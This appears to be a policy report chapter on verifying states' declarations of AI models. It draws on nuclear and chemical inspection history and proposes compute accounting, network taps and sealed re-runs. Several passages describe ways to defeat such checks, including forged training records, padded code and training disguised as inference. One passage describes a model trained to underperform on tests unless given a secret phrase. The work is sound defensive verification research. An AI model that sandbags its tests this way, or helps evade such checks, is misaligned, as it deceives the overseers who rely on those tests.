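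On 9 February 1993 the agency formally requested access to this building and to another site at Yongbyon that it suspected of holding waste. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in non-compliance. Nobody had located the missing plutonium. The agency had told North Korea that it could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms", which could mean anything from enough for a laboratory experiment to enough for a bomb. *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (Carlson, 2020) states more definitely that the country had failed to declare a quantity of plutonium. More than thirty years after the declaration, the IAEA (2024) reported that it still could not verify that North Korea's declarations were correct and complete.

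A later agreement limited where inspectors could look. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its main plants at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors stayed there until 2002 to monitor the freeze. Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, points out that they had no authority to check anywhere else except one reactor site at Taechon. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, an accusation that monitoring Yongbyon could not settle. Similarly, testing the models a state lists cannot show whether it has left out a more capable one.

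### How South Africa's records supported its declaration

South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and then joined the NPT in July 1991. That autumn, its first declaration to the IAEA covered its nuclear material but did not mention the weapons, and the treaty did not require it to describe a programme that had ended. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993 and invited the agency to check his account. The inspectors had to establish that South Africa had not kept enough highly enriched uranium for a seventh weapon.

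Inspectors went through the daily operating records of South Africa's enrichment plant, interviewed its staff and measured the material that remained. The records were useful because an enrichment plant separates natural uranium, which is about 0.71 per cent uranium-235, into a small enriched product and a large depleted remainder called tails, without changing the total amount of uranium-235. If the product is 90 per cent uranium-235 and the tails are 0.30 per cent, each kilogram of product takes about 218 kilograms of natural uranium. A South African weapon used roughly 55 kilograms of product, so a hidden weapon would have required about 12 tonnes of natural uranium and left almost as much in tails. Hiding this would have meant falsifying the figures for both the natural uranium and the tails, along with the plant's operating records.

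But such a calculation is sensitive to small errors. Suppose a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium. With tails at 0.30 per cent, it could have made about 458 kilograms of the 90 per cent product, and with tails at 0.25 per cent, about 514. The difference is about the amount in one South African weapon. The IAEA at first found apparent discrepancies in the South African plant's uranium-235 balance and spent many months investigating them. In September 1993 it reported no indication that the declared inventory was incomplete. It did not reach the broader conclusion that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010.

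The government had shredded many of its weapon design papers, but the plant's production records survived. The government also wanted the inspectors to believe its declaration, and it let them visit undeclared sites. The case shows that a cooperative state with good records can convince inspectors that its declaration is complete, even after it has destroyed the weapons themselves. We can learn much less from it about a state that is trying to deceive inspectors.

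### Why the Soviet and Syrian omissions lasted so long

The Soviet Union was a founding party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and bans germ weapons. It expanded its weapons programme anyway, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The convention did not provide for inspectors. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. From 1987 the Soviet Union filed the annual declarations that members of the convention had agreed to exchange, and these disclosed no weapons work.

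In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme from the inside. British and American experts visited several institutes in January 1991 and left with strong suspicions, but their hosts still denied everything. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Kanatjan Alibekov, one of Biopreparat's most senior managers, moved to the United States the same year and supplied far more detail. Tens of thousands of people had worked in the programme, yet none of them gave a foreign government a full description until 14 years after the convention took effect. The declarations did little to expose the programme because nobody had the right to test them.

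Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checked Syria's 2013 chemical weapons declaration, which listed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), everything removed from the country in 2014 has since been destroyed, as have all 27 declared production facilities. Yet the OPCW has never accepted the declaration as accurate and complete. According to Mishra's *UN Hails New Era Of Cooperation Over Syria’s Chemical Weapons Stockpile* (2025), Bashar al-Assad's government amended it 20 times without satisfying the inspectors.

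Inspectors made major progress only after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government opened sites, arranged interviews with former weapons experts and handed over boxes of documents. In May 2026, inspectors visiting undeclared locations found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets that Assad's government had not declared. The Syrian state news agency SANA reported 54 bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, similar to types used in attacks in 2017 and 2013. In June, Syria added a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents to its declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*.

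Many questions about Syria's declaration remain open, even with a cooperative government. The OPCW has raised 26 issues with the declaration since 2014 and counted 19 as unresolved in May 2026. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*, written after the June amendments, gives the same count. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. SANA reports that visits to 32 suspected sites and written reports on 14 more have shortened that list considerably, but it gives no new total. In early November, an OPCW team identified what was probably more weapons equipment, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

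Some of the evidence may be gone for good. Syria's foreign minister has said that Assad's government hid or destroyed records, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The OPCW is also waiting for the results of a Syrian army investigation into 75 undeclared cylinders that disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Russia's delegate argued at the Security Council that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and that its discoveries needed careful checking, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) mentions an IAEA finding that the former government had also failed to report nuclear material.

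In all four cases with an omission, doubts arose well before proof, though in Iraq only by days:

| Case | Clock starts | Strong reason for doubt | Proof or admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, enrichment | Declaration, April 1991 | About 10 weeks | About 11 weeks |
| North Korea, plutonium | Declaration, May 1992 | About 2 months | None so far |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | Convention in force, 1975 | About 4 years | About 17 years |
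| Syria, chemical weapons | Declaration, October 2013 | About 1 year | About 12½ years |

Inspectors or outsiders could often raise a doubt by themselves, but proof usually required access that the state controlled. Iraq granted that access after a military defeat, and Syria and Russia did so after a change of government. North Korea never did. For a capability declaration, the doubt is more useful than the proof. Proof that arrived after 12 years would probably concern a model nobody still used. A contradiction found within two months would still concern a model that matters, because the frontier, at 14 points a year, moves only a little over two points in that time.

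### What the IAEA changed after 1991

The IAEA already had a legal basis for looking beyond declared sites. According to Carlson, a standard safeguards agreement gives the agency both the right and the obligation to ensure that inspections cover all of a state's nuclear material, including any it hasn't declared. In practice, the agency had checked declared material and rarely used its power to look elsewhere. Requesting a special inspection amounted to an accusation, and North Korea responded to such a request in 1993 by announcing that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

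The Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the agency's board approved in 1997, made wider access more routine. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many of these places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. Baker adds that inspectors can visit nearly any location in the country when they have a question to resolve, and wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect stray particles of nuclear material. They also have wide authority to interview people in the nuclear programme. National intelligence agencies may pass on tips, although no treaty obliges them to.

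A detailed declaration is useful even if the state lies in it. If a state reports only a false total for its missiles, a rival would need to know about many bases to refute it. If the state reports the number at each base, Baker notes, a single inspection may be enough. Similarly, a list of AI models that gives each model's parent, training dates and chips would offer many more chances to find a contradiction than a list of names and scores.

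A state has to accept the protocol separately, so a state with something to hide can decline. Where a protocol is in force and the evaluation is favourable, the IAEA can report that it has found no indication that the state diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities. From these findings it concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This conclusion rests partly on finding no indication of undeclared material, which is weaker than establishing that none exists.

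How much a clean inspection report should reassure a rival depends on how likely the search was to find a violation. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has a hidden plant, and assume for simplicity that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they would find signs of a real plant 70 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers the rival's estimate to about 3 per cent. If they would find signs only 20 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to about 8 per cent. A finding of "no indication of an unlisted, stronger model" would therefore be of little use without an estimate of how often the search would have found one. Searching harder does not convince everyone, either. In 2002 and 2003, American and British intelligence agencies attributed weapons to Iraq that it no longer had.

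Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used nuclear verification systems, including IAEA inspections under the Additional Protocol and the inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia made of each other's missiles. At most a few states are known to have attempted serious violations under these systems, and the systems detected all of those violations. This record is encouraging, but it includes few attempts and would omit any violation that nobody discovered.

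### How much plutonium can go missing in honest accounts

Inspectors can miss material even at a plant that they visit every day, because no measurement is exact. To check a plant that handles plutonium, they draw up a balance over some period:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + material received) − (material shipped + closing stock)

With perfect measurements and no theft, the result would be zero. In practice it varies around zero, and the variation grows with the amount of material. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho was designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects the measurement error at a large plant of this type to have a standard deviation of about 1 per cent of the year's output, which at Rokkasho would be about 80 kilograms. That is ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount from which it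 assumes someone could make a first nuclear bomb.

Even if nothing were stolen, the plant's balance would be off by more than 80 kilograms about one year in three, so inspectors cannot treat every gap of that size as theft. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years, they have to set the alarm at about 130 kilograms missing. A theft would then have a 95 per cent chance of setting off the alarm only if it reached about 260 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

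Closing the accounts more often helps somewhat. In one month the plant would handle about 670 kilograms, with an error of about 7 kilograms, so inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 22 kilograms. But a patient thief could take 700 grams a month and have a significant quantity within a year. Some errors also repeat. If an instrument always reads 1 per cent too high, the monthly errors add up to the full 80 kilograms by the end of the year.

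This is why inspectors do not rely on accounts alone. Baker describes how the IAEA puts material in containers that reveal tampering and installs its own cameras. If nobody has opened a container since its contents were last measured, that measurement still holds and no new error comes in. Inspectors also check a plant's layout during and after construction for other ways to remove material. Comparing a data centre's declared workloads with the work its chips did would raise the same problem, since a small percentage error on a very large total can be enough computation to train a model.

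### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Baker says nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium mainly because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because the material is rare and gives off radiation. Someone who has handled it may also leave particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth years later. A model file gives off no radiation or particles, and a developer can delete it in seconds. Deleting one copy also does not show that no others exist.

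Nuclear material also lasts, so in 1993 inspectors could still measure uranium that South Africa's plant had enriched in the 1980s and compare it with the records. Computation leaves no similar material behind, and nobody can examine a chip years later and learn whether it trained a model or forecast the weather. Electricity readings, computer logs and staff may still provide evidence, but only if somebody kept the readings or logs, or can find the staff.

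AI also has no equivalent of the 8-kilogram significant quantity. That quantity is a convention, and a skilled designer might need less, but it rests on physics that does not change from year to year. No two states have agreed on an amount of compute that marks a dangerous model. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP determines which developers have legal duties, but falling just below it does not make a model harmless. Any agreed amount would also go out of date. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would take about 10²⁵ in 2029. Comparing test scores avoids this problem, except when a rival has to judge what a state could have built with missing compute.

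Records could replace some of the evidence that physical measurements provide. Applied to AI, the South African method would compare records that different people kept for different purposes. A developer's training log records when a run started, how long it lasted and how many chips it used. The data centre's owner knows which chips were busy, the electricity supplier knows how much power the site drew, and the chip seller knows how many chips it delivered. To hide a large run, a state would have to alter all of these records so that they still agreed.

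Baker describes a case that shows how such a story can fail. Syria bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral, and told the IAEA that it was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria's atomic energy agency had stopped the remaining deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA concluded was very likely a secret reactor. None of these documents described a reactor, but they were inconsistent with Syria's explanation.

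Inspectors could find inconsistencies in a declaration of AI models, as they did with North Korea's plutonium. Developers often train one model partly on text written by another, so the log of a listed model might refer to training data from a model that is not on the list. A model that can accurately describe events after the stated end of its training would also be inconsistent with its record. However, a careful state could remove such evidence from a log before handing it over, which is much easier than changing the isotopes in a tank of waste. Logs are therefore most useful if the state commits to them cryptographically during training, before it knows which details will later need to match.

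Who keeps the records also matters. If Chinese officials suspected American officials and companies of working together, they would learn little from a log that only those officials and companies had handled. American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese log. Evidence from a supplier in a third country is harder for either state to control, but there may be little of it for chips that a state designs, makes and uses at home.

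Baker is nevertheless fairly optimistic. He considers rules on training models with thousands of specialised chips, checked through mechanisms built into the chips, and asks whether states have managed obstacles like the main ones these rules would face. One obstacle is secrecy, but nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed the locations of nuclear weapon bases, so states might also be willing to tell rivals where their data centres are. His rough calculations suggest that inspecting chips in data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. Legal powers and precedents are lacking, but he observes that all of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

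Baker's optimism depends on preparations. Engineers would first have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing what the chips are computing. States would also need to set up a limited system early, with powers they could extend quickly once they had the will. Baker thinks states are probably less willing to accept costly checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, but he expects this could change as the risks become more pressing.

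Baker's argument applies only partly to capability declarations. His nuclear precedents show that rivals can accept inspectors in sensitive places, which was far from obvious beforehand, but not that inspectors could find a stolen model or a stronger version that a developer trained on a few hundred chips, because neither has a close nuclear equivalent. His case is strongest for large training runs, which are hard to hide because they use so many chips and because several organisations would normally hold records of them.

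The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they extended inspections to long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. The United States and China could similarly start by ordering their developers to preserve training logs now, and decide later who may read them. Neither government would have to reveal anything yet. If they wait until they have agreed on inspections, the logs from earlier years may no longer exist.

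## Checking that known data centres did only the work declared

Preserved logs help a rival only if it can compare them with what the chips actually did. In compute accounting, inspectors make this comparison by checking that the declared workloads of known data centres add up to all the work their chips did. Any work left over is unexplained compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) outlines a procedure in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors confirm that the register is accurate. The owner then shows that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) remain for a violation.

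Scher and Thiergart were considering a limit on the size of training runs. Verifying a capability declaration also requires inspectors to trace every large training workload to a named model and test that model. Otherwise, a state could account for every chip-hour and still leave its best model undeclared.

### Counting the chips and measuring their activity

The number of chips at a site limits how much work it could have done, so a site with 10,000 chips can supply at most 240,000 chip-hours a day. If states let inspectors in, Scher and Thiergart think they could immediately start counting the chips at declared data centres and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. (Chips at undeclared sites are a separate problem.) Electricity meters on each server's supply would show how long the chips ran. Baker and colleagues think this part needs little new research, since cloud companies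 already charge by the chip-hour.

It is much harder to find out what a chip did during those hours. A chip's utilisation, the share of its maximum speed it achieves, ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the workload and how well engineers have set it up. Inspectors could look for evidence inside the chip, on the cables between machines, or in the power supply.

A chip feature called secure boot allows only approved system software to start. That software could sign a certificate for each workload, recording which code and data produced which result. An owner might delete inconvenient certificates, so the chip would also count the certificates it issued. If the counter stood at 5,000 and inspectors had received 4,990, they would know ten were missing.

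On-chip logs give the most direct view, but inspectors have to trust the chip. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would rely on an American design, and American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei's chips. This kind of technology also has a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Engineers often cannot repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this approach as needing more research before governments could rely on it in data centres.

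Network taps copy the data that machines send each other. A tap between individual chips would capture the most, but data there moves at terabytes a second through proprietary connections, some of them packaged with the chips, so engineers would have to redesign cutting-edge hardware to fit one. Taps between servers are easier to fit but capture less. Even so, a single one would copy about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep only a sample or process the data as it arrives.

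Power sensors can be added to existing chips without redesigning them. One sensor per chip would give the smallest errors but require millions of sensors, while one per rack of servers would be cheaper and less precise. The readings are hard to interpret because the energy a chip needs for one operation depends on the number format, how much data it moves and its temperature. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the cluster's speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

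### Committing to records and re-running a sample

The owner also records each workload's code, data, starting model and result, and the chips and hours it took. The owner must fix these records with a cryptographic commitment before learning which ones inspectors will check.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a way to check that a data centre did only the work declared, while keeping confidential data in the building. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and presents the design as a working draft for criticism. Taps on the links into and out of a group of servers compute short codes, called hashes, from all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The owner keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest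 that says which stretch of traffic belonged to which workload.

Later, the inspectors pick stretches of the recorded work at random. The owner supplies the original data to computers in a sealed room at the data centre. These computers check that the data match the hashes and rerun the workload. An owner who cannot supply matching data fails the check. If the data match but the new result differs from the recorded one, the record may be false or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the two sides have to investigate.

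Neither side needs to trust the other's tap. An optical splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors' tap sends out. The owner computes the same hashes independently and can check whether the tap has sent anything else.

The re-run needs powerful chips that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" in which inspectors provide and guard the chips, while the owner controls what information leaves the room. Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever fully trust the same complex chip. He notes that nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In his design, each side has its own small, simple device, which passes the inputs to an ordinary AI machine, withholds the claimed answer and then compares it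 with the machine's result. Withholding the answer makes it hard for a machine that has been tampered with to fake a match.

Inspectors can afford this because they need to re-run very little. If a share f of the records is false and inspectors pick n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The total number of records hardly affects this chance. A state with a million chips would produce almost nine million records a year if each covered 1,000 chip-hours, and re-running the work in 300 of them would occupy about 34 chips for a year.

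The formula assumes that re-running a false record always exposes it. If half of the false records passed, inspectors would need about 600 checks for the same 95 per cent. Honest records may also sometimes fail. If one in 1,000 did, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. Inspectors also have to sample by compute rather than by number of records, or a developer could hide a huge training run in a single record among a million small ones.

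Random checks are likely to miss a forgery that affects only a small part of the record. An owner could join the first half of one training run to the second half of another and present them as a single run. In a record with 10,000 segments, only the one at the join would fail, and checking 300 segments at random would have a 3 per cent chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights.

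A more ambitious forger could write "training" code that simply copies finished weights out of a data file. The code would give the recorded result every time inspectors ran it, although no training had taken place. Baker and colleagues would require training code to have the standard form:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is the set of weights after step i, and each g is a gradient, the direction of change computed from the training data at that step. The function u is a short rule that turns the gradients so far into the next change in the weights. Inspectors could compute the gradients with their own code, which would give the owner much less room to cheat. They could also check that the owner used the training data in a random order, and that each saved version performs better on the data most recently used to train it than on older data, as real models tend to. Baker and colleagues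 acknowledge that researchers have done only limited testing of such defences and that someone may find a new attack.

### Adding up the total

Re-running records can show that a record is false, but it cannot reveal work that nobody recorded. For that, inspectors compare the records with the total:

unexplained compute = work the chips did or could have done − work declared and checked

A state with one million chips like the H100, each with a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, could do about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. If the account of this computation is accurate to within 5 per cent, up to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be missing without anyone noticing. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, then one of the most capable models, so a 5 per cent error could hide a training run of that size.

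Inspectors would have to bring the error below 4 per cent to rule out a second training run the size of Grok 4's, and below 0.8 per cent to rule out a run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. They would also have to keep reducing the error every year, because the same percentage represents more compute as the stock of chips grows.

Even 5 per cent would be difficult with meters and sensors alone, mainly because of utilisation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could assume a certain efficiency and work out how long the declared work should have taken:

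chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per hour × utilisation)

If inspectors assume that chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, but the owner's engineers have secretly reached 50, the declared work takes only four-fifths of the time inspectors expect. That leaves a fifth of the chip-hours free for undeclared work. With a million chips, this is 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, enough to train Grok 4 about six times. If inspectors assume 50 per cent, an honest owner who only manages 40 cannot explain a fifth of the chip-hours. Baker and colleagues would assume the best efficiency achievable in practice and help honest owners reach it. But this would mean teaching a rival to get more out of its chips, and they acknowledge that such technology transfer has political drawbacks.

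In a second method, inspectors estimate how many operations a chip did by multiplying the energy it used by the number of operations it can do per unit of energy. That number depends on the workload, so the same energy reading can correspond to several totals, which an owner can exploit. Suppose one server can do either 100 units of workload A or 200 units of workload B in an hour, while another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The owner could claim that each server spent the hour on the job it does slowly, producing 100 units of A and 100 of B, but actually swap the jobs, finish both in half an hour and leave the other half free for undeclared work. Inspectors can prevent this by requiring owners to declare a sensible allocation of jobs to servers.

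The third method compares power use over time with the pattern the declared workload should produce. Training and inference often produce different patterns, as do training runs with different designs. However, an owner might be able to compress a workload into fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual pattern. Baker and colleagues recommend research on whether this is feasible.

Using the methods together should help, because an owner who beats the assumed efficiency may also produce an unexpected power pattern. Baker and colleagues still think that measurements from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a relatively small undeclared share. In the example above, even a small share is enough to train a model like Grok 4. The account is still useful, because without it a rival would have to assume that any part of the 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP might have gone into a secret model. An account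 with a 5 per cent error reduces that amount by a factor of twenty. Working out what a state could build with the remainder requires knowledge of models, which the measurements don't provide.

### Tracing the work to a tested model

Suppose a developer records a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, every sampled segment re-runs correctly, and the total compute matches the meter readings. The rival then knows that the run happened, but not how capable the resulting model is or whether it is on the declared list.

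Each training record must therefore contain a fingerprint of the model the run started from and of every version it saved. Cankaya gives a similar rule as an example of what states might agree, under which developers would commit to all saved versions and their training data without revealing them. Inspectors could then draw up a family tree of models. Every large run should lead either to a model on the list or to one that inspectors have tested and found to score at most δ points above the best listed model. This includes runs the developer calls failures and runs whose models it shelved, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

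A training run can save hundreds of versions of a model, and testing them all would be expensive. Inspectors could test the last version and, because it is not always the best at everything, a random selection of earlier ones. They could also test any version that the inference records show the developer went on to use heavily. A developer that runs one version on thousands of chips for a month presumably considers it a good one.

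Inspectors can also use the inference records from known data centres to detect some models that were stolen or trained at a hidden site. Baker and colleagues suggest that every model in large-scale use should have a declared training history. A stolen or secretly trained model would have none, so the state could not run it at scale in a known data centre without falsifying records. A state that ran such a model on a few dozen chips would probably escape notice.

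A test can understate a model's ability even when inspectors have the right file. A developer could train a model to do badly unless the instructions contain a secret phrase, then withhold the phrase from the inspectors. Baker and colleagues list hidden behaviour of this kind as a way to undermine safety tests, and suggest checking the training data for signs of it. The accounts provide another check. A model's performance usually improves with training compute in a fairly regular way, so inspectors should be suspicious if a run ten times larger than its predecessor produces a weaker model. They could also compare the test answers with a sample of the model's recorded work, and ask for an explanation if, for example, the model fails simple programming tests in the sealed room but writes most of its developer's software.

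### Workloads that are hard to check

Some honest workloads are hard to account for, and a dishonest state could imitate them. For example, chips often calculate an intermediate result during training, discard it to save memory and calculate it again later. They therefore do more operations than the model requires, and inspectors who compare power readings with the model's size have to allow for the repeats. Baker and colleagues would limit the ratio of operations performed to operations required. An agreement could also ban recalculation altogether, but this would make training much less efficient.

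An owner could also hide work by running a job once, declaring it twice and using the spare time for something else. Inspectors can search the records for near-identical jobs and expect owners to store results they need repeatedly. It is harder to catch an owner who fills the declared code with pointless operations and then doesn't run them. A compiler or an AI model that reads code might spot the padding, but Baker and colleagues consider this probably the hardest to counter of the tricks for inflating declared work.

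Scientific work raises a different problem because AI chips can also simulate weather, molecules or nuclear explosions. Inspectors can check many simulations the way they check training, by re-running the steps between two saved states and comparing the results. Some outputs, such as those of cryptocurrency mining, are easier to check than to produce. A state could also move its simulations to ordinary processors, so that inspectors would not need to account for them. Inspectors can also question implausible claims, such as an AI company saying it spent $1 billion of compute on weather forecasts.

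Military workloads need the same checks with more secrecy. A defence ministry could keep its data in a secure building and bring out only the parts that inspectors' computers had selected. The re-run would then take place in a room that releases only the result, "matches" or "does not match". A military might accept this for logistics or satellite images, but it is unlikely to do so for weapons design, even if engineers assure it that the room is secure.

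Many AI workloads give slightly different results each time, even on the same machine. Chips round off after every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and fast chips do not always add them in the same order. Baker and colleagues conclude that exact repetition is feasible for inference. They identify six causes of variation and a remedy for each, such as recording the random numbers used, re-running requests in the same batches and calculating with whole numbers. Training is harder to repeat exactly, although Google DeepMind used fully repeatable infrastructure for the first version of Gemini. Where exact repetition is not possible, inspectors would have to measure the normal variation and investigate results outside it. In some training experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, this variation was small compared with the differences that cheating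 caused.

Reinforcement learning is probably the hardest case to check. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Most of the compute can go into the attempts, which are inference, so inspectors who look only for training could miss most of a run. Suppose a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 80 per cent of its compute on attempts, and the state declares these as answers to customers. The state then has to hide only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the compute in the million-chip account.

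In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data during training, so random data order, one of the main defences against forged training records, doesn't help. Baker and colleagues would instead ask the owner for the program that generated the data and check that it hadn't shaped the data to support a forgery. The family tree should also help, because in the usual form of reinforcement learning the attempts come from the model being trained. Re-running a supposed customer request would therefore show that an unlisted model had answered it. A state could avoid this by training the secret model on a listed model's attempts, though the secret model might then be weaker.

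Scher and Thiergart favour a physical limit on training. Engineers could wire chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could serve a finished model, because text takes little data to send, but it could not exchange with other groups the much larger updates that training on many chips requires. The limit would be less effective for reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts at tasks are also text. The state would still have to send each group a fresh copy of the model as it improved, which would be slow for a one-terabyte model.

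### What exists and what engineers would have to build

All three proposals rely on random checks of recorded work, but they differ on how soon inspectors could begin and what they could trust:

| Proposal | Available now | Still to build | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections, chip counts, cameras | Data centres both sides trust; secure processors beside AI chips | Inspections at once; one processor design tested in under two years, then fitted to existing chips; most other methods need years of research |
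| Baker and colleagues | Early on-chip security features | Vetted sensors and taps, small trusted clusters, software that detects forged records | No date; depends on funding, pilots and tests by skilled attackers |
| Cankaya | Commercial network taps, fibre splitters, one-way links | Simple tamper-resistant taps, sealed rooms with independent computers | Weeks or months as a design requirement |

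Cankaya aims for a system that engineers can assemble from available parts, ideally for less than 1 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, and the Frankfurt exchange has 60 devices that copy and time-stamp its traffic. But no exchange has to assume that a foreign government is attacking its taps. Cankaya's open questions include how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and what traffic typically enters and leaves an AI data centre.

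His design is also less ready for training than for inference, although training matters more for a capability declaration. Inference can run within groups of a few hundred chips, and a tap on each group's outside link captures the requests and answers. A training run may span a whole cluster and exchange enormous amounts of data inside it. Inspectors would have to tap either the links into and out of the whole cluster or the fast links inside it, and engineers are still testing whether this is practical.

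*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one component in more detail. Processors that are not mutually trusted check the tap's hashes before the hashes are sent out. The method provides raw evidence of what passed in and out of a cluster. It does not address whether the declared work was permissible, or cover chips outside known sites.

Researchers have also begun to collect data on the harder problem of an owner who hides one workload inside another. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) cites recordings of the electric current drawn by Nvidia H200 chips during training, inference and other work. In some recordings, training is hidden in periods declared as serving users. This is the right kind of test for a capability declaration, because a state that trained a secret model in a known data centre would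 probably do something similar. To show how inspectors would fare against a government, the test would also need an opponent who knows the detection method and shapes the current to defeat it. The paper also cites several other 2026 studies on detecting training through power use and chip readings, and a set of instrumented chips that the engineering firm Amodo Design has built for security research. Cankaya reports that Amodo is also working on taps and has begun experimenting with filling a machine's memory with random data, which would show that the machine has no room for a hidden model.

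On-chip methods have had at least one practical trial. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute used existing security features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot showed that the tests can run, but because the participants were cooperating, it did not show that the protection would withstand a hostile state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing an earlier source, says that these features did not yet work across many AI chips at once, although newer chips may have changed this.

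Research on secure devices attached to AI chips has received little money compared with the cost of the data centres that such devices would monitor. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for it in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related work. If the United States and China reached an agreement tomorrow, they could probably have chip counts, electricity meters and committed logs in place within months, but taps and sealed rooms that could withstand attacks by each other's intelligence services would more likely take years.

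### If classified data centres are exempt

If classified sites were exempt, all of their capacity would be unexplained compute, because inspectors would have no records or meters to check. American intelligence agencies might buy about 75,000 chips with the $9 billion they have requested. In a year, those chips could do about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. Even a perfect account of every commercial data centre in the United States would not reassure Beijing about a model trained on those chips, and Washington would have the same problem with exempt Chinese sites.

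States could also abuse a full exemption. A state could declare any data centre classified, or do its most sensitive training run at one that already was. The two sides would at least have to list the exempt sites in advance and agree on a maximum number of exempt chips. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can check a limit on chips without knowing what the chips do. The inspectors could count the chips before delivery to the site and again when the state retires them.

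Keeping exempt sites below 10²⁶ FLOP a year would require a limit of about 8,000 H100-equivalents, which intelligence agencies would probably find far too low. Even this limit would not fully protect the declaration, because a state could train a copy of its best declared model further at the classified site. The margin δ would have to allow for this extra training.

The slow connections that Scher and Thiergart propose might allow a higher limit. Engineers would wire the chips into small groups before the site opened, and cameras or seals would show whether anyone had changed the wiring. The site could then run models for analysts but would be poorly suited to training a large one. American agencies reportedly want their new chips for running models, so they would lose relatively little. However, they would have to let a rival's inspectors check the cabling from time to time, or find a third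 country that both governments trust to do it.

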